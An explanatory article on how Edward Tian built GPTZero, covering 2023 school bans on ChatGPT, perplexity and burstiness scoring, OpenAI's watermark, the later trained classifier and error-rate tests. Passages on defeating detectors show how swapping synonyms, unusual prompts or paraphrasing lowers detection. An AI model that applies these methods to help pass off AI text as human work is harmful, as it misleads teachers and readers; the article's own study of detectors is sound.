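# How Edward Tian founded GPTZero in January 2023

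## What was happening in schools when GPTZero appeared?

GPTZero is a program that estimates whether a person or an AI system wrote a text. Edward Tian, a 22-year-old computer science student in his last year at Princeton, wrote the first version over his winter break and put it online on 2 January 2023, just under five weeks after ChatGPT came out. American school districts were cutting off access to ChatGPT at the time, and teachers had few ways of telling whether a student or a chatbot had written an essay. Teachers were among GPTZero's first users. Tian later built a company around the program with Alex Cui, and in June 2026 Superhuman, the software company formerly called Grammarly, agreed to buy it.

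### ChatGPT and the school essay

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and follows instructions in writing, on 30 November 2022. Users can ask follow-up questions or request changes to its answers. OpenAI (2022) called the release a research preview and hoped to learn from users where the system was weak. ChatGPT was free to anyone with an internet connection and easier to use than GPT-3, the company's model from 2020. Millions of people tried it in the first weeks, according to *Schools declare war against a new tech tool* (O'Brien, 2023).

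ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. Aaronson, who was then working on AI safety at OpenAI, described how such models generate text in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* in November 2022. The model handles text as a sequence of tokens, drawn from a set of about 100,000 words, parts of words and punctuation marks. It uses the tokens so far to compute the probability of each possible next token. OpenAI's server picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Because of the random draw, the same request usually produces a different text each time.

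ChatGPT writes by predicting likely next words, which does not ensure that its statements are true. OpenAI warned at the launch that it sometimes gave "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". WTOP's *DC region schools ban AI tool ChatGPT* (2023) noted that it also lacked information about events after 2021 and sometimes made up references. Those weaknesses often did not matter much for a homework essay on the causes of the Civil War.

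Schools already had plagiarism checkers, which compare a submitted text with existing documents and report how much of it matches. But an essay newly generated by a language model has no original for the checker to find. Khalil and Er (2023), in *Will ChatGPT get you caught?*, ran 50 ChatGPT essays on various topics through two popular checkers, which mostly rated them as original. Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts*, ran a similar test on summaries of scientific papers. On a free checker, the median score was 0% plagiarized for the ChatGPT versions and 62.5% for the real ones. On iThenticate, a paid service for professionals, the medians were 27 for the ChatGPT versions and 100 for the real ones. The real abstracts presumably scored so high because the checkers found the published articles themselves.

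Teachers could see the problem by typing one of their own assignments into ChatGPT. One high school English teacher argued in *The Atlantic* that the chatbot meant the end of high school English.

### The blocks

Los Angeles Unified, the country's second-largest school district, blocked ChatGPT on all its networks and devices in December 2022. A spokesperson said the district wanted to "protect academic honesty" while it assessed the risks and benefits. Chalkbeat, an education news site, reported the statement on 6 January 2023 in *New York City schools blocked ChatGPT*, a survey of large districts.

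Seattle Public Schools blocked ChatGPT on school devices the same month. Its spokesman, Tim Robinson, told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, that the district "requires original thought and work from students". Seattle went further than most districts. District Administration, a magazine for school leaders, listed six other writing sites that the district blocked, including Jasper, Rytr and WordAI.

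New York City, the largest district, confirmed its block on ChatGPT on Tuesday 3 January. The education department cited "negative impacts on student learning" and concerns about the safety and accuracy of the content. Its spokeswoman, Jenna Lyle, added that the tool gave quick answers but did not build critical thinking or problem-solving skills. Schools that wanted to study the technology could ask for access, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks*.

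Sources disagree about when the New York block began. O'Brien reported for the Associated Press that officials started it that same week, and dated their statement to Thursday 5 January. But Lyle told the magazine Government Technology in an email that the department had blocked the tool in December, after schools asked it to (*New York City Department of Education Bans ChatGPT*). That account is more specific and comes from the department itself. It also fits Chalkbeat's report that officials "confirmed" the block on the Tuesday. Most likely, the block was in place by the end of December and became news on 3 January. Some later accounts, including Ta and West (2023) in *Should schools ban or integrate generative AI in the classroom?*, call New York the first district to act. Los Angeles has the better claim, because Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose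 AI Moratoriums*, puts its ban shortly before New York's.

Other districts became part of the story in January, though some had acted earlier:

- Baltimore County, Maryland, told Chalkbeat that it had blocked the site on student devices "earlier in the school year", without making or changing any policy.
- Montgomery County, also in Maryland, had a block in place as of 3 January. A spokeswoman said that students must use technology "responsibly, ethically and cautiously".
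- Fairfax County, Virginia, gave a legal reason. It pointed to the Children's Internet Protection Act, a federal law on keeping harmful online material away from pupils, and said that nobody had yet fully assessed whether ChatGPT was suitable for minors.
- Austin, Texas, cited both academic integrity and child safety, according to Ta and West.

The web filter in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, blocked ChatGPT automatically, the district's technology chief told Axios (*Charlotte-Mecklenburg Schools devices don’t allow access to ChatGPT, but should they?*, 2023). So a "ban" reported that winter could be a considered decision about cheating, a precaution about child safety, or a default setting. Many large districts did not block ChatGPT. Chicago was still reviewing it, Philadelphia left it open, and Jefferson County, Kentucky, said nobody had raised a concern about it. A spokesperson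 for Cobb County, Georgia, thought it could be valuable when used by a good teacher.

### What a block could not stop

A district controls its own laptops and Wi-Fi, but not students' phones or home computers. DeMatha Catholic High School in Maryland had blocked ChatGPT on the Chromebooks it issued. During a theology class, a student put his phone on the next chair, opened the chatbot and typed its answers into his Chromebook. The principal, Daniel McMahon, told WTOP about the incident and said some of his teachers planned to move to oral exams by the end of the year.

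Joseph South, chief learning officer of the International Society for Technology in Education, said that a student needed very little skill to get around a school's block on ChatGPT by generating text at home and pasting it into the district's system for handing in work. Mary Beth Hertz, a teacher in Philadelphia, expected districts to have to start over with each new tool, which she compared to "playing whack-a-mole". She also thought the blocks were unfair, because the students who could not get around them would mostly be those whose families could not afford a device or an internet connection. Both critics spoke to Klein (2023) for *New York City Blocks ChatGPT at Schools. Should Other Districts Follow?*, an *Education Week* article of 4 January.

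Andreas Oranje, a vice president at the Educational Testing Service, which develops standardized tests, told Klein that blocking ChatGPT was a bad idea because it was now "a fact of life" and schools prepare students for life. He wanted teachers to design assignments that still exercised the intended skills when students had the chatbot, though he admitted this was hard. Adam Stevens, a history teacher at Brooklyn Tech in New York, partly blamed the assignments. He told Chalkbeat that people had said the same things about Google 15 or 20 years earlier as they now said about ChatGPT, and that schools had since trained students "to pursue rubric points and not knowledge", which makes ChatGPT a threat if only the points count. He suggested having a class take apart a ChatGPT answer together and improve on it.

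The *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose proposed treating the chatbot like a calculator, allowed for some assignments and not for others. He argued that teachers should assume any student working unsupervised was probably using a chatbot. Ryan Watkins, who teaches educational technology at George Washington University, also compared it to a calculator, though he could see the sense in a block that gave teachers time for training.

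The critics were right that students could get around the blocks. That objection is weaker than it looks, because New York had cited learning, safety and accuracy as well as cheating, and Los Angeles had presented its block as temporary. The harder problem was timing, since redesigning a year's assignments takes months and the essays were already coming in. In January, teachers still had to decide whether a student had written a suspicious essay.

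### Detecting AI text before GPTZero

An AI text detector estimates how likely it is that a language model wrote a given text. Its detection rate is the share of AI-written texts that it correctly identifies. A false positive is a human-written text that it labels as AI-written. In a school, a false positive can lead to an accusation against an honest student.

A detection rate means little without the false positive rate. Gao and colleagues gave human reviewers a mix of real and ChatGPT-written abstracts, and the reviewers caught 68% of the ChatGPT ones but wrongly flagged 14% of the real ones. If a teacher did equally well with a class of 30 in which three students had used ChatGPT, the teacher would catch about two of the three and wrongly suspect about four of the other 27, so most of the suspected students would have done their own work. School essays are not scientific abstracts, though,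 and a teacher who knows a student's usual writing has more to go on. Khalil and Er asked ChatGPT whether it had written their 50 essays, and it did better than the plagiarism checkers. But ChatGPT had written all 50, so the test could not measure false positives, and a program that always answered yes would have got a perfect score.

One public detector existed, but it was built for GPT-2, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI had published it in November 2019 with the largest version of GPT-2. The company had further trained an existing language model, RoBERTa, to distinguish GPT-2's output from WebText, the collection of web pages used to train GPT-2. The detection rate was about 95% on text from that largest version. OpenAI judged this too low to rely on the detector alone and advised combining it with human judgment and information about where a text came from. It also found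 that text from larger models was harder to detect, and expected the trend to continue. ChatGPT came from the newer GPT-3.5 series, so the 95% rate did not show how well the detector would work on a student's essay in 2023. People still used GPT-2 detection. Hugging Face, a hub for open-source AI, offered a GPT-2 detector online, and a philosophy professor in South Carolina who happened to know of it said that he had caught a student with it, according to Michigan Public's *A college student created an app*, an NPR story of January 2023.

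OpenAI was also working on a watermark, a hidden statistical signal in the text itself. Aaronson, whose project it was, explained in his lecture how it worked. A secret key assigns every short run of tokens a score that looks random to anyone without the key. When several next tokens are equally likely, the server picks the one with the highest score instead of picking at random. Readers don't notice the difference, but over a long passage the scores add up to a far higher total than chance would give, and anyone with the key can compute it. The OpenAI engineer Hendrik Kirchner had built a working prototype, in which a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough to detect the watermark. The signal would survive a few changed words or reordered sentences, but a student could defeat it by having another AI program paraphrase the text.

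OpenAI had not released the watermark when the blocks made news. It told reporters that week that it was "already developing mitigations to help anyone identify text" from ChatGPT, but the detector teachers had at the time was for an older model.

Tian and the school districts reacted separately to ChatGPT. GPTZero came out on 2 January, the day before New York's block, the country's biggest school ban, became public, so the announcement can't have prompted Tian to write it. Nor can GPTZero have prompted the block, if Lyle's December date is right. Tian may have heard about Los Angeles or Seattle, but the motive he gave NPR was the spread of AI plagiarism, and he did not want to stop people from using ChatGPT.

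### New York changes course

New York's schools chancellor, David Banks, announced the end of the block on 18 May 2023 in an essay, *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard*. He wrote that the initial caution had been justified, but that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what the technology could do for students and teachers. He also pointed out that the block had never been a complete ban. The department had put ChatGPT on the same restricted list as YouTube, Netflix and Roblox, and schools could ask for access. Klein (2023), in *180 Degree Turn*, reported that by October the district was setting up an AI policy lab with other districts.

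New York City tightened its rules again in September 2026. The Mayor's Office announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for students in classes for two-year-olds through 8th grade, along with five supervised pilot programs for at most 50,000 high school students (*Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026).

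## How did Tian build the first version, and how did it work?

Tian wrote GPTZero in about three days at a coffee shop in Toronto, drawing on research he had already done at Princeton. The program ran a submitted text through GPT-2, an older language model that anyone could download, and measured how predictable the wording was. It treated very predictable wording as a sign that AI had written the text.

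### Tian's studies and journalism

Tian had been studying GPT-3 for a couple of years when ChatGPT came out. In the fall of 2022 he worked on detecting GPT-3's writing at Princeton's Natural Language Processing Lab, according to Michigan Public's *This 22-year-old is trying to save us from ChatGPT*, an NPR story from January 2023. AI detection was also the subject of his senior thesis, according to *Edward Tian ’23 creates GPTZero, software to detect plagiarism* in The Daily Princetonian, the student newspaper. In a Toronto Life interview, *These technologies are brilliant, but we need safeguards against them*, Tian recalled the first lecture of a course he had taken on natural language processing. The professor showed the class one text by a person and one by an AI system and asked which was which, and many students couldn't tell.

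He also took a year off from Princeton to work on misinformation, looking at automated Facebook accounts that already had AI-generated faces. ChatGPT made him wonder what would happen if those bots could also talk like people.

Tian planned to become a journalist. He was a senior news writer for the student paper, had worked with investigators at the open-source investigations outlet Bellingcat, and had reported on disinformation with the BBC Eye Investigations team. When GPTZero took off, he had just accepted a fellowship with the visual investigations team at the *New York Times*. "I never wanted to be a founder", he told Lichtenberg (2026) in the *Fortune* profile *'We don't want to be a policeman of the Internet'*.

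Tian credits some of his interest in detection to John McPhee, a *New Yorker* writer who taught a writing class at Princeton for more than 40 years. Tian took the class in its last year and was the only computer science student in it. McPhee used to tell the class that "no one will ever write in just the way that you do". GPTZero relied on a statistical version of that idea. It treated a text as less likely to be a person's work if a language model could easily have predicted it.

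### Three days in a coffee shop

Tian went home to Toronto for the holidays with, he said, "a bunch of free time". He wrote the code at a Second Cup coffee shop in Etobicoke, the part of the city he comes from.

Tian wrote the app in three days, but the research behind it had taken at least a semester. He already had some of the detection technology on his laptop from his thesis work. He also used GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code while a programmer types. Copilot ran on GPT-3, the kind of model whose writing the app was meant to detect. He put the finished app on Streamlit, a platform that hosted it for free, and announced it on Twitter on 2 January.

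In *Schools Out*, a later company newsletter, Tian recalled that the first text he tried was "Frame of Reference", a 2015 *New Yorker* piece by McPhee. Voicebot's *Deepfake Text Detector Tool GPTZero Spots AI Writing* (2023) reproduced a demonstration he posted with it on 3 January. NPR described a demonstration video in which the program correctly distinguished a *New Yorker* story from a LinkedIn post by ChatGPT. Those two texts were easy to tell apart, so the result was little evidence of how the program would do on a tenth-grader's book report. Tian emailed McPhee the news, and McPhee replied, "Dazzling the cyberzone. What next?"

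In a press release of 10 May 2023, GPTZero (2023) said that Tian had built the prototype "out of his dorm room". Early interviews contradict this. Tian described the Toronto coffee shop to both Toronto Life and The Daily Princetonian, and The Daily Beast's *A College Kid Built an App That Sniffs Out Text* also places him in his local coffee shop over winter break. CTV News' *Teachers are lining up for a ChatGPT detector created by this 22-year-old* (2023) places the work in Toronto too. The company might have meant the thesis code, some of which Tian presumably wrote on campus. But the app that people used came from Toronto, and the dorm room detail is probably borrowed from the usual student startup story.

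Sources also disagree on the dates. The best-supported launch date is 2 January 2023, which The Daily Princetonian and NPR both reported that month. In *Schools Out*, Tian himself said he launched it on New Year's Day. Brain Bar's festival page, *The wunderkid making a fool of ChatGPT*, dates the three-day build to December 2022. Tian may well have started in the last days of that month, since NPR reported that he was still working on New Year's Day, but a December launch is much less likely. TechCrunch reported in 2024 that he had launched a first version as a web app in December, and that 30,000 people swarmed the app and crashed it. NPR reported the same thing about the week after 2 January, so TechCrunch seems to have described the same launch but given the wrong month.

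### Perplexity

Tian said GPTZero used GPT-2 to measure text, according to Giant Freakin Robot's *We Can Now Detect AI-Written Content Thanks To One College Student*. *On the Generalization of Training-based ChatGPT Detection Methods* (2023), an academic comparison of detectors, adds that the model was fine-tuned, or given some extra training, and that GPTZero used it even on text from ChatGPT. NPR's explanation that GPTZero "basically uses ChatGPT against itself" is therefore only loosely true. GPT-2 served as a stand-in for ChatGPT, on the assumption that wording that is likely under ChatGPT would also be likely under GPT-2.

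GPTZero used GPT-2's next-word predictions to score a text. For each word, it took the probability that GPT-2 had given to that word based on the words before it. In *Perplexity, burstiness, and statistical AI detection*, Tian gives the example of a sentence that begins "Hi there, I am an AI". A model would most likely continue with "assistant". If the next word is "potato", the model gives it a very low probability, which makes a human author more likely.

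Perplexity combines all these probabilities into one number. For a text of N words, the standard formula is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(word | preceding words))

Here p(word | preceding words) is the probability of a word given everything before it. The formula takes the logarithm of each probability and averages them over the text, so that long and short texts are comparable. The minus sign and the exponential then turn the average into a positive number that is easier to interpret. A perplexity of 10 means that the text was as hard to predict as if the model had faced 10 equally likely options at every word. (Real models work with tokens instead of whole words, but the calculation is the same.)

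If four words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4, the product of those probabilities is 0.04, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 1/0.04, or about 2.2. If the third word is a surprising one with a probability of 0.01, the product falls to 0.0008 and the perplexity more than doubles, to about 5.9.

ChatGPT mostly picks words that it rates as likely, so its text tends to have low perplexity. The minimum is 1, for a text in which the model gave every word a probability of 100%, and there is no maximum, although Tian recounted in his newsletter *new year, new features, new model* that he had told a reporter the range was "0 to infinity". The company's rule of thumb was that a text with a perplexity above 85 more likely than not came from a person. At 85, the typical word has a probability of 1/85, or about 1.2%. Tian cautioned that perplexity has no absolute scale. A stronger language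 model predicts the same text better and gives it a lower perplexity, so the threshold of 85 applies only to the model that GPTZero was using.

Researchers had already used model probabilities to detect AI text. GLTR, a method that Gehrmann and colleagues published in 2019, also ran a text through a model such as GPT-2 and recorded whether each word was among the model's top 10 guesses, its top 100, its top 1,000 or further down. It then used the number of words in each of these four groups to classify the text. Tian put a related measurement on a web page that teachers could use without technical knowledge, and added a second one, burstiness.

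### Burstiness

In GPTZero, burstiness is how much perplexity varies from sentence to sentence. Tian argued that a person can easily write one AI-like sentence by accident but tends to vary wording and sentence structure over a whole document. A language model applies the same rule to every word it picks, so its sentences should be about equally predictable. He considered GPTZero the only statistical detector to use burstiness.

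One way to calculate it is to work out the perplexity of each sentence separately and then take the standard deviation, which measures how far the values typically lie from their average. Here are two invented documents of three sentences each:

| Document | Perplexity of each sentence | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 30, 32, 34 | 32 | 1.6 |
| Uneven | 40, 180, 95 | 105 | 58 |

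The even document looks like AI on both measures because its average score is well below 85 and its sentences all score about the same. The uneven document looks human, although its opening sentence, which scores 40, would seem suspicious on its own.

The standard deviation is an example here of how to measure burstiness. *On the Generalization of Training-based ChatGPT Detection Methods* gives it as GPTZero's formula, but the paper is not the most reliable guide, because the same passage reverses the perplexity test, with high perplexity pointing to AI. GPTZero's help page, *How do I interpret burstiness or perplexity?*, defines burstiness only as how much the perplexity varies over the document.

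It is also unclear how the first version weighed the two numbers. According to the help page, burstiness had no set threshold and was one of several factors. Ailiverse's *Open-Sourced GPTZero* (2023), an imitation that outside developers published at the end of January, averaged the GPT-2 perplexities of the sentences and compared the result with a threshold, but Tian's code may have worked differently. Tian told Toronto Life that users of the beta got a black-and-white verdict. GPTZeroX added highlighting of suspicious passages two weeks later.

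### Where the method goes wrong

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is, which is only indirect evidence of who wrote it. Most of GPTZero's early mistakes follow from relying on this measure, because people sometimes write predictably and AI text is sometimes surprising.

Perplexity is unreliable for short texts because each word has a large effect on the score. In the four-word example, one unusual word raised the perplexity from 2.2 to 5.9. In a 400-word text with the same mix of probabilities, that substitution would raise it only from 2.24 to 2.26. Burstiness is also unreliable for short texts, since two or three sentences are too few to show how much a writer's sentences vary. Tian acknowledged in his January newsletter that the beta did poorly on short texts.

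Plain human writing can get scores typical of AI text. Ars Technica gave the example of "I'd like a cup of coffee", which a person might well write and a language model would easily predict. *The Perplexity Trap* (Banerjee, 2026) points out that European patent law requires clear and concise claims, which pushes human drafters toward the low perplexity and low burstiness typical of AI text. Students who have learned to write five-paragraph essays with stock transitions are probably in a similar position, as are people writing in a second language, who tend to stick to common words. The Daily Princetonian reported that by the summer of 2023 a Stanford study had warned that AI detectors could be biased against second-language writers.

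Famous texts such as the US Constitution are an extreme case. Language models have seen the Constitution so often in training that they can predict much of it word for word. Each word's probability is then close to 1, and so is the perplexity. Tian gave Ars Technica essentially this explanation for why GPTZero flagged the Constitution as AI-written, saying that the program "predicts text likely to be generated by large language models" and that the Constitution is such a text. Long quotations from well-known sources could lower the perplexity of a student's own essay in the same way.

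Students who use AI can raise the perplexity score by editing the text. Suppose ChatGPT's essay has a perplexity of 50, and the student replaces one word in ten with a synonym that is a thousand times less likely. Ignoring the effect on the words that follow, the perplexity doubles to about 100, which is above the threshold of 85, because the tenth root of 1,000 is about 2. If the student edits some sentences more than others, burstiness rises too. Tian's newsletter listed lightly edited AI text among the beta's weak points.

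An unusual prompt can have the same effect without any editing, because the detector receives only the essay. If a student asks ChatGPT to compare beekeeping with chess, the essay will mention both hives and endgames. ChatGPT assigns those words a high probability because of the prompt, but GPT-2 would assign them a low one without it.

Changing the threshold does not solve these problems, because raising it catches more AI text but also flags more human writing as AI, and lowering it does the reverse. Tian said from the start that the program was not foolproof.

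### The switch to a trained classifier

GPTZero phased out its perplexity and burstiness calculation during 2023. By the summer, it had added deep learning and a search for matching text on the web, and for a time the calculation was one of seven indicators. That autumn, the company dropped both measures and switched entirely to a deep-learning system. Even so, Epoch AI, a research group that tested a May 2026 version of GPTZero, still wrote that it relied on perplexity and burstiness.

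*GPTZero*, the company's technical report (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026), describes the replacement as a classifier, a neural network that learns to sort texts into categories from labeled examples. It learns whatever patterns separate the human texts in its training data from the AI ones, and isn't programmed to look for predictable wording. The company chose this approach because it did better than perplexity-style methods on text similar to the training data.

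Newer detectors that use the older method do badly on recent AI text, at least in the company's own tests. Binoculars, a 2024 program that compares the predictions of two language models, was designed to handle surprising prompts like the one about beekeeping. Adam and colleagues tested it on text from four newer models, including GPT-5.2. When set to flag 1% of human texts, it caught 41.9% of the AI-written essays and none of the AI-written scientific abstracts. They attribute this to the fact that such programs score text with older open models, which no longer write much like the newest commercial ones. GPT-2 would presumably have the same problem today.

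The classifier's training collection holds about 28.5 million documents. More than half are news articles and only 234,000 are essays, though the company can adjust how much of each kind it uses. The network may learn to rely on accidental differences between the human and AI examples. In one collection of scientific papers, a human example was all in lower case with stray spaces around the punctuation, while an AI example had normal formatting. A network could do well on data like that just by checking for capital letters. The company looks for such accidents and removes them before training. It also lets users dispute a verdict, then groups the disputed documents to see which kinds of text it should collect next.

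The classifier sorts documents into human, AI and mixed. Within the AI category, it distinguishes purely AI-written text, human text polished by AI, and AI text reworded by AI. The mixed category fixes an ambiguity in detectors that give a single percentage. A score of 50% could mean either high confidence that AI wrote half the document or a 50% chance that AI wrote all of it. GPTZero now gives separate probabilities for the three main categories, as well as an AI probability for every sentence. The network is trained to minimize its error on the whole document plus a weighted error on the individual sentences.

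The company trains its classifier to catch AI text that has been edited. It makes examples for this by rewording AI texts with a chatbot, translating them through as many as four languages, and running some through commercial services that promise to make AI text look human.

The new verdicts are harder to explain. A perplexity score has a definite meaning, and anyone with the same language model can recalculate it. The company keeps the classifier's design secret, and even a public network of this kind doesn't provide a simple reason for each answer. Deep Scan estimates how much each sentence contributed to the verdict, but Adam and colleagues acknowledge that the sentences it picks out may not have caused the verdict. They also report that the classifier can have trouble with text from older, weaker models such as GPT-2.

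## How did GPTZero spread, and did its claims hold up?

GPTZero became famous through one tweet, which had more than 7 million views within ten days. Tian's first accuracy figures came from his own testing. The outside tests of January 2023 were small and gave conflicting results, but one makes his claim of a very low false positive rate hard to believe. The company's current detector is a different program and does much better in tests.

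### The tweet and the crash

On the evening of 2 January, Tian tweeted, "I spent New Years building GPTZero", an app he said could "quickly and efficiently" tell a ChatGPT essay from a human one. *Can This New App Detect AI-Generated Text?*, an article on the Philippine news site Inquirer, later embedded the tweet. He also posted his demonstrations on the McPhee piece and the LinkedIn post by ChatGPT. Then he went to bed, expecting "maybe a few dozen people at best" to try the app, as he recalled in Michigan Public's *This 22-year-old is trying to save us from ChatGPT*.

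By morning, Tian's phone was full of messages from journalists, teachers and principals, some of them in France and Switzerland. He told Lee (2023), in the NPR radio report *A new tool helps teachers detect if AI wrote an assignment*, that his high school principal, his English teacher and college admissions officers had also written to him. The app had crashed under the traffic. Tian apologized in GPTZero's newsletter and offered to email people when the app was working again. Streamlit then gave him more memory and other resources, according to NPR's *A college student created an app that can tell whether AI wrote an essay*.

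Some sources, including CTV News and Castagnone's South China Morning Post article *Who is Edward Tian?*, date the launch to 3 January rather than 2 January. Time zones probably explain the difference. Alex Valaitis linked to Tian's launch tweet in *Combating AI plagiarism with AI*, a Twitter thread from that month. A tweet's ID number contains the time of posting, and the ID in that link gives 00:17 on 3 January in Coordinated Universal Time, which was 7:17 p.m. on 2 January in Toronto. The Inquirer's embedded copy of the tweet shows 3 January.

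### How many people used it?

The early figures are easy to confuse because some count people who tried the app, some count sign-ups for updates, and the largest counts views of a tweet. Many of them came from Tian. He gave the figure of 7 million views to the *Washington Post*, whose 12 January story also ran in News India Times as *Was that essay written by AI?*. The wording there could suggest that the app had 7 million views, but The Daily Princetonian's *Edward Tian ’23 creates GPTZero, software to detect plagiarism from AI bot ChatGPT* makes clear that the tweet had them.

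The smallest sign-up figure is also the least well supported. 21CTO's *How a 22‑Year‑Old Built GPTZero to Spot AI‑Written Text*, a repost on a developer site, reports more than 2,000 sign-ups within hours but doesn't name a source.

| Figure | What it counts | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 2,000 | Sign-ups | Within hours of the launch | 21CTO |
| Over 30,000 | People who had tried the app | First week | NPR |
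| 80,000 | People who had accessed the app | Mid-January | Castagnone |
| Over 7 million | Views of the launch tweet | By 12 January | News India Times |
| Over 300,000 | People who had tried the app | By 7 February | CTV News |
| 33,000 | Teachers on the waiting list for a version built for them | By 7 February | CTV News |

The three counts of people who used the app are consistent, rising from 30,000 after a week to 80,000 in mid-January and 300,000 in early February. The tweet reached far more people than the app did, since a view only required Twitter to display the post on someone's screen. The Daily Princetonian also reported that people in 40 states and 30 countries had "downloaded" GPTZero, but it was a website, so they must have visited it.

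GPTZeroX had 39,700 visitors and 2.2 million calls in one day, according to GPTZero's newsletter. Tian and his new teammates moved to a new website that night, and the site stayed up this time. There were about 55 calls per visitor, so a call can't mean a person. It probably means a single request to the detection program, which organizations could also send automatically.

### What the press and Tian said

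Much of the coverage presented GPTZero as help for teachers. NPR's story of 9 January opened with worried teachers who "now have a new tool of their own". The Daily Beast labelled its story "Bot cop". The BBC, the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* also covered the app. In *There's a Problem With That App That Detects GPT-Written Text*, on the technology site Futurism, Tangermann complained of a "storm of breathless coverage" and thought Tian was more aware of the app's faults than the reporters were. This was a little unfair to NPR, whose story did mention that users had found mistakes and that Tian admitted the app wasn't foolproof.

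The *Washington Post* asked two computer scientists about GPTZero. Karthik Narasimhan, Tian's thesis adviser, said it worked surprisingly well for something Tian had built so quickly. Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University worried about students whose plain style happens to resemble AI text, asking, "Are you going to fail somebody?" He suggested that professors could have students write in class on paper, or ask them about the work they handed in.

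Tian mostly argued for transparency, saying in nearly every interview that people deserve to know whether a person or a machine wrote what they are reading. He opposed blanket bans like New York's because students could use ChatGPT at home and needed to learn how to use it. He told Lee that the answer had to be "somewhere in the middle", between students who no longer do any homework and schools that ignore the technology. A teacher might see that ChatGPT had written a whole essay, or that a student had used it sensibly for part of one, and decide what to do. But Tian told Tech & Learning's *What is GPTZero?* that the first version wasn't designed for a mix of human and AI text, which made it badly suited to the second case.

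Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist, tweeted in January that "ChatGPT plagiarism" was "a complete non-issue" and asked, "If you can't out-write a machine, what are you doing writing?" That is a reasonable challenge to a professional, whose readers mostly care about the result. It makes less sense for a 15-year-old, who writes essays to learn how, and whose teacher needs to know what the student can do without help. Michigan Public raised a separate objection, that readers can be misled. People know that a stranger wrote the verse in a greeting card, but they may not know that ChatGPT wrote an apology they receive.

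### Tian's accuracy figures

Tian told Tech & Learning that GPTZero could detect ChatGPT's writing more than 98% of the time and had a false positive rate of less than 2%. These are separate claims, but they may have come from a single result. A false positive rate below 2% means that GPTZero correctly identifies more than 98% of human texts, and someone could easily have mistaken that figure for the share of ChatGPT texts it detects.

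Tian described one test in the BBC's *ChatGPT: Student builds app to sniff out AI-written essays*. He took news articles by BBC journalists, had ChatGPT write articles from the same headlines, and ran both sets through GPTZero. He said it told them apart with a false positive rate below 2%. Using the same headlines was a good idea because it kept the app from relying on differences in topic. But the BBC's story doesn't give the number of articles, and a test on professional news writing is a poor guide to how the app would perform on homework.

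The test data may also overlap with the app's training data. In his newsletter that week, Edward Tian listed five outlets that had covered him, including the BBC, and remarked that GPTZero had been "trained on" one of them, but he didn't name it. If it was the BBC, he may have tested the app on the kind of text he had tuned it for, which usually makes a result look better than it would on other text.

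### The outside tests of January 2023

Voicebot, a news site about voice technology and AI, tested GPTZero within two days of the launch. The site used text from six AI tools, including ChatGPT and several based on GPT-3. GPTZero caught the AI text every time and correctly identified human text in more than a dozen cases. The site noted that Tian didn't yet have enough data to measure accuracy.

GPTZero did worse in Futurism's test. Tangermann gave it 16 texts of at least 300 words, eight from Futurism's archives and eight by ChatGPT. It correctly identified seven of the ChatGPT texts and six of the human ones. He concluded that a teacher using the app would falsely accuse "nearly 20 percent" of students.

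That percentage seems to come from dividing the wrong numbers. GPTZero misclassified three of 16 texts, or 19%, but one of the three was a ChatGPT text that it failed to flag, which is a false negative. It wrongly flagged two of the eight human texts, so its false positive rate was 25%. With only eight human texts, the true rate for writing of this kind could be anywhere from about 3% to 65%.

The test was small, but it is evidence against Tian's claimed 2% false positive rate. If GPTZero flagged only 2% of such human-written texts, the chance of two or more false positives among eight would be about 1%. The one ChatGPT text it missed is consistent with his claimed 98% detection rate, since a detector with that rate would miss at least one of eight texts about 15% of the time.

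GPTZero had more trouble with shorter texts. The blog post *Right now, it’s hard to rely on apps that claim to detect ChatGPT writing* describes giving it a sonnet by ChatGPT more than once, including on 30 January. Each time, GPTZero classified the sonnet as probably written entirely by a human. A sonnet has only 14 lines, and Tian had already admitted that the beta did poorly on short texts.

By the spring, GPTZero claimed to classify 99% of human articles and 85% of AI articles correctly, Times Higher Education reported. These figures were more believable than its earlier ones, which included a 98% detection rate for AI text. The detection rate may have fallen because the company made the program more cautious or tested it on harder texts.

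### What the error rates mean for honest students

If a school checks 1,000 essays that students wrote themselves, a detector with a 2% false positive rate flags 20 of them. At 20%, the rate Tangermann gave, it flags 200.

Even at the lower rate of 2%, a student who hands in ten honest essays in a year has about an 18% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. That figure assumes the mistakes are independent. They probably aren't, because a student with a plain, predictable style runs a higher risk on every essay, while others may never be wrongly flagged.

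Tian told Tech & Learning, "I don't want anybody making definitive decisions", and pointed out that he had built the app over the holidays. Many teachers came to rely on detectors anyway. In *AI Detectors Falsely Accuse Students of Cheating*, Davalos and Yin (2024) reported for Bloomberg that about two-thirds of teachers regularly used them. They described Moira Olmsted, who saved for months to return to college while working full-time and raising a toddler, and was then accused of using AI on an assignment.

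### OpenAI's own classifier

OpenAI released its own new detector on 31 January 2023, four weeks after GPTZero. Its authors included Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Scott Aaronson, who had worked on the company's watermark. The detector was a language model trained further on pairs of human and AI texts on the same topic. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reports that it detected 26% of AI texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human texts in a "challenge set" of English texts. It was very unreliable on texts shorter than 1,000 characters, and OpenAI advised against using it as the main basis for a decision. The company withdrew it on 20 July because of its low accuracy.

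The next table applies the published rates to a school with 1,000 essays written by students and 100 written by ChatGPT. The last column shows the share of flagged essays that students wrote themselves.

| Rates from | Honest essays flagged | ChatGPT essays caught | Honest share of flagged essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian in Tech & Learning: 98% detection, 2% false positives | 20 | 98 | 17% |
| Tangermann's counts: 7 of 8 and 2 of 8 | 250 | 88 | 74% |
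| GPTZero in Times Higher Education: 85% and 1% | 10 | 85 | 11% |
| OpenAI: 26% and 9% | 90 | 26 | 78% |

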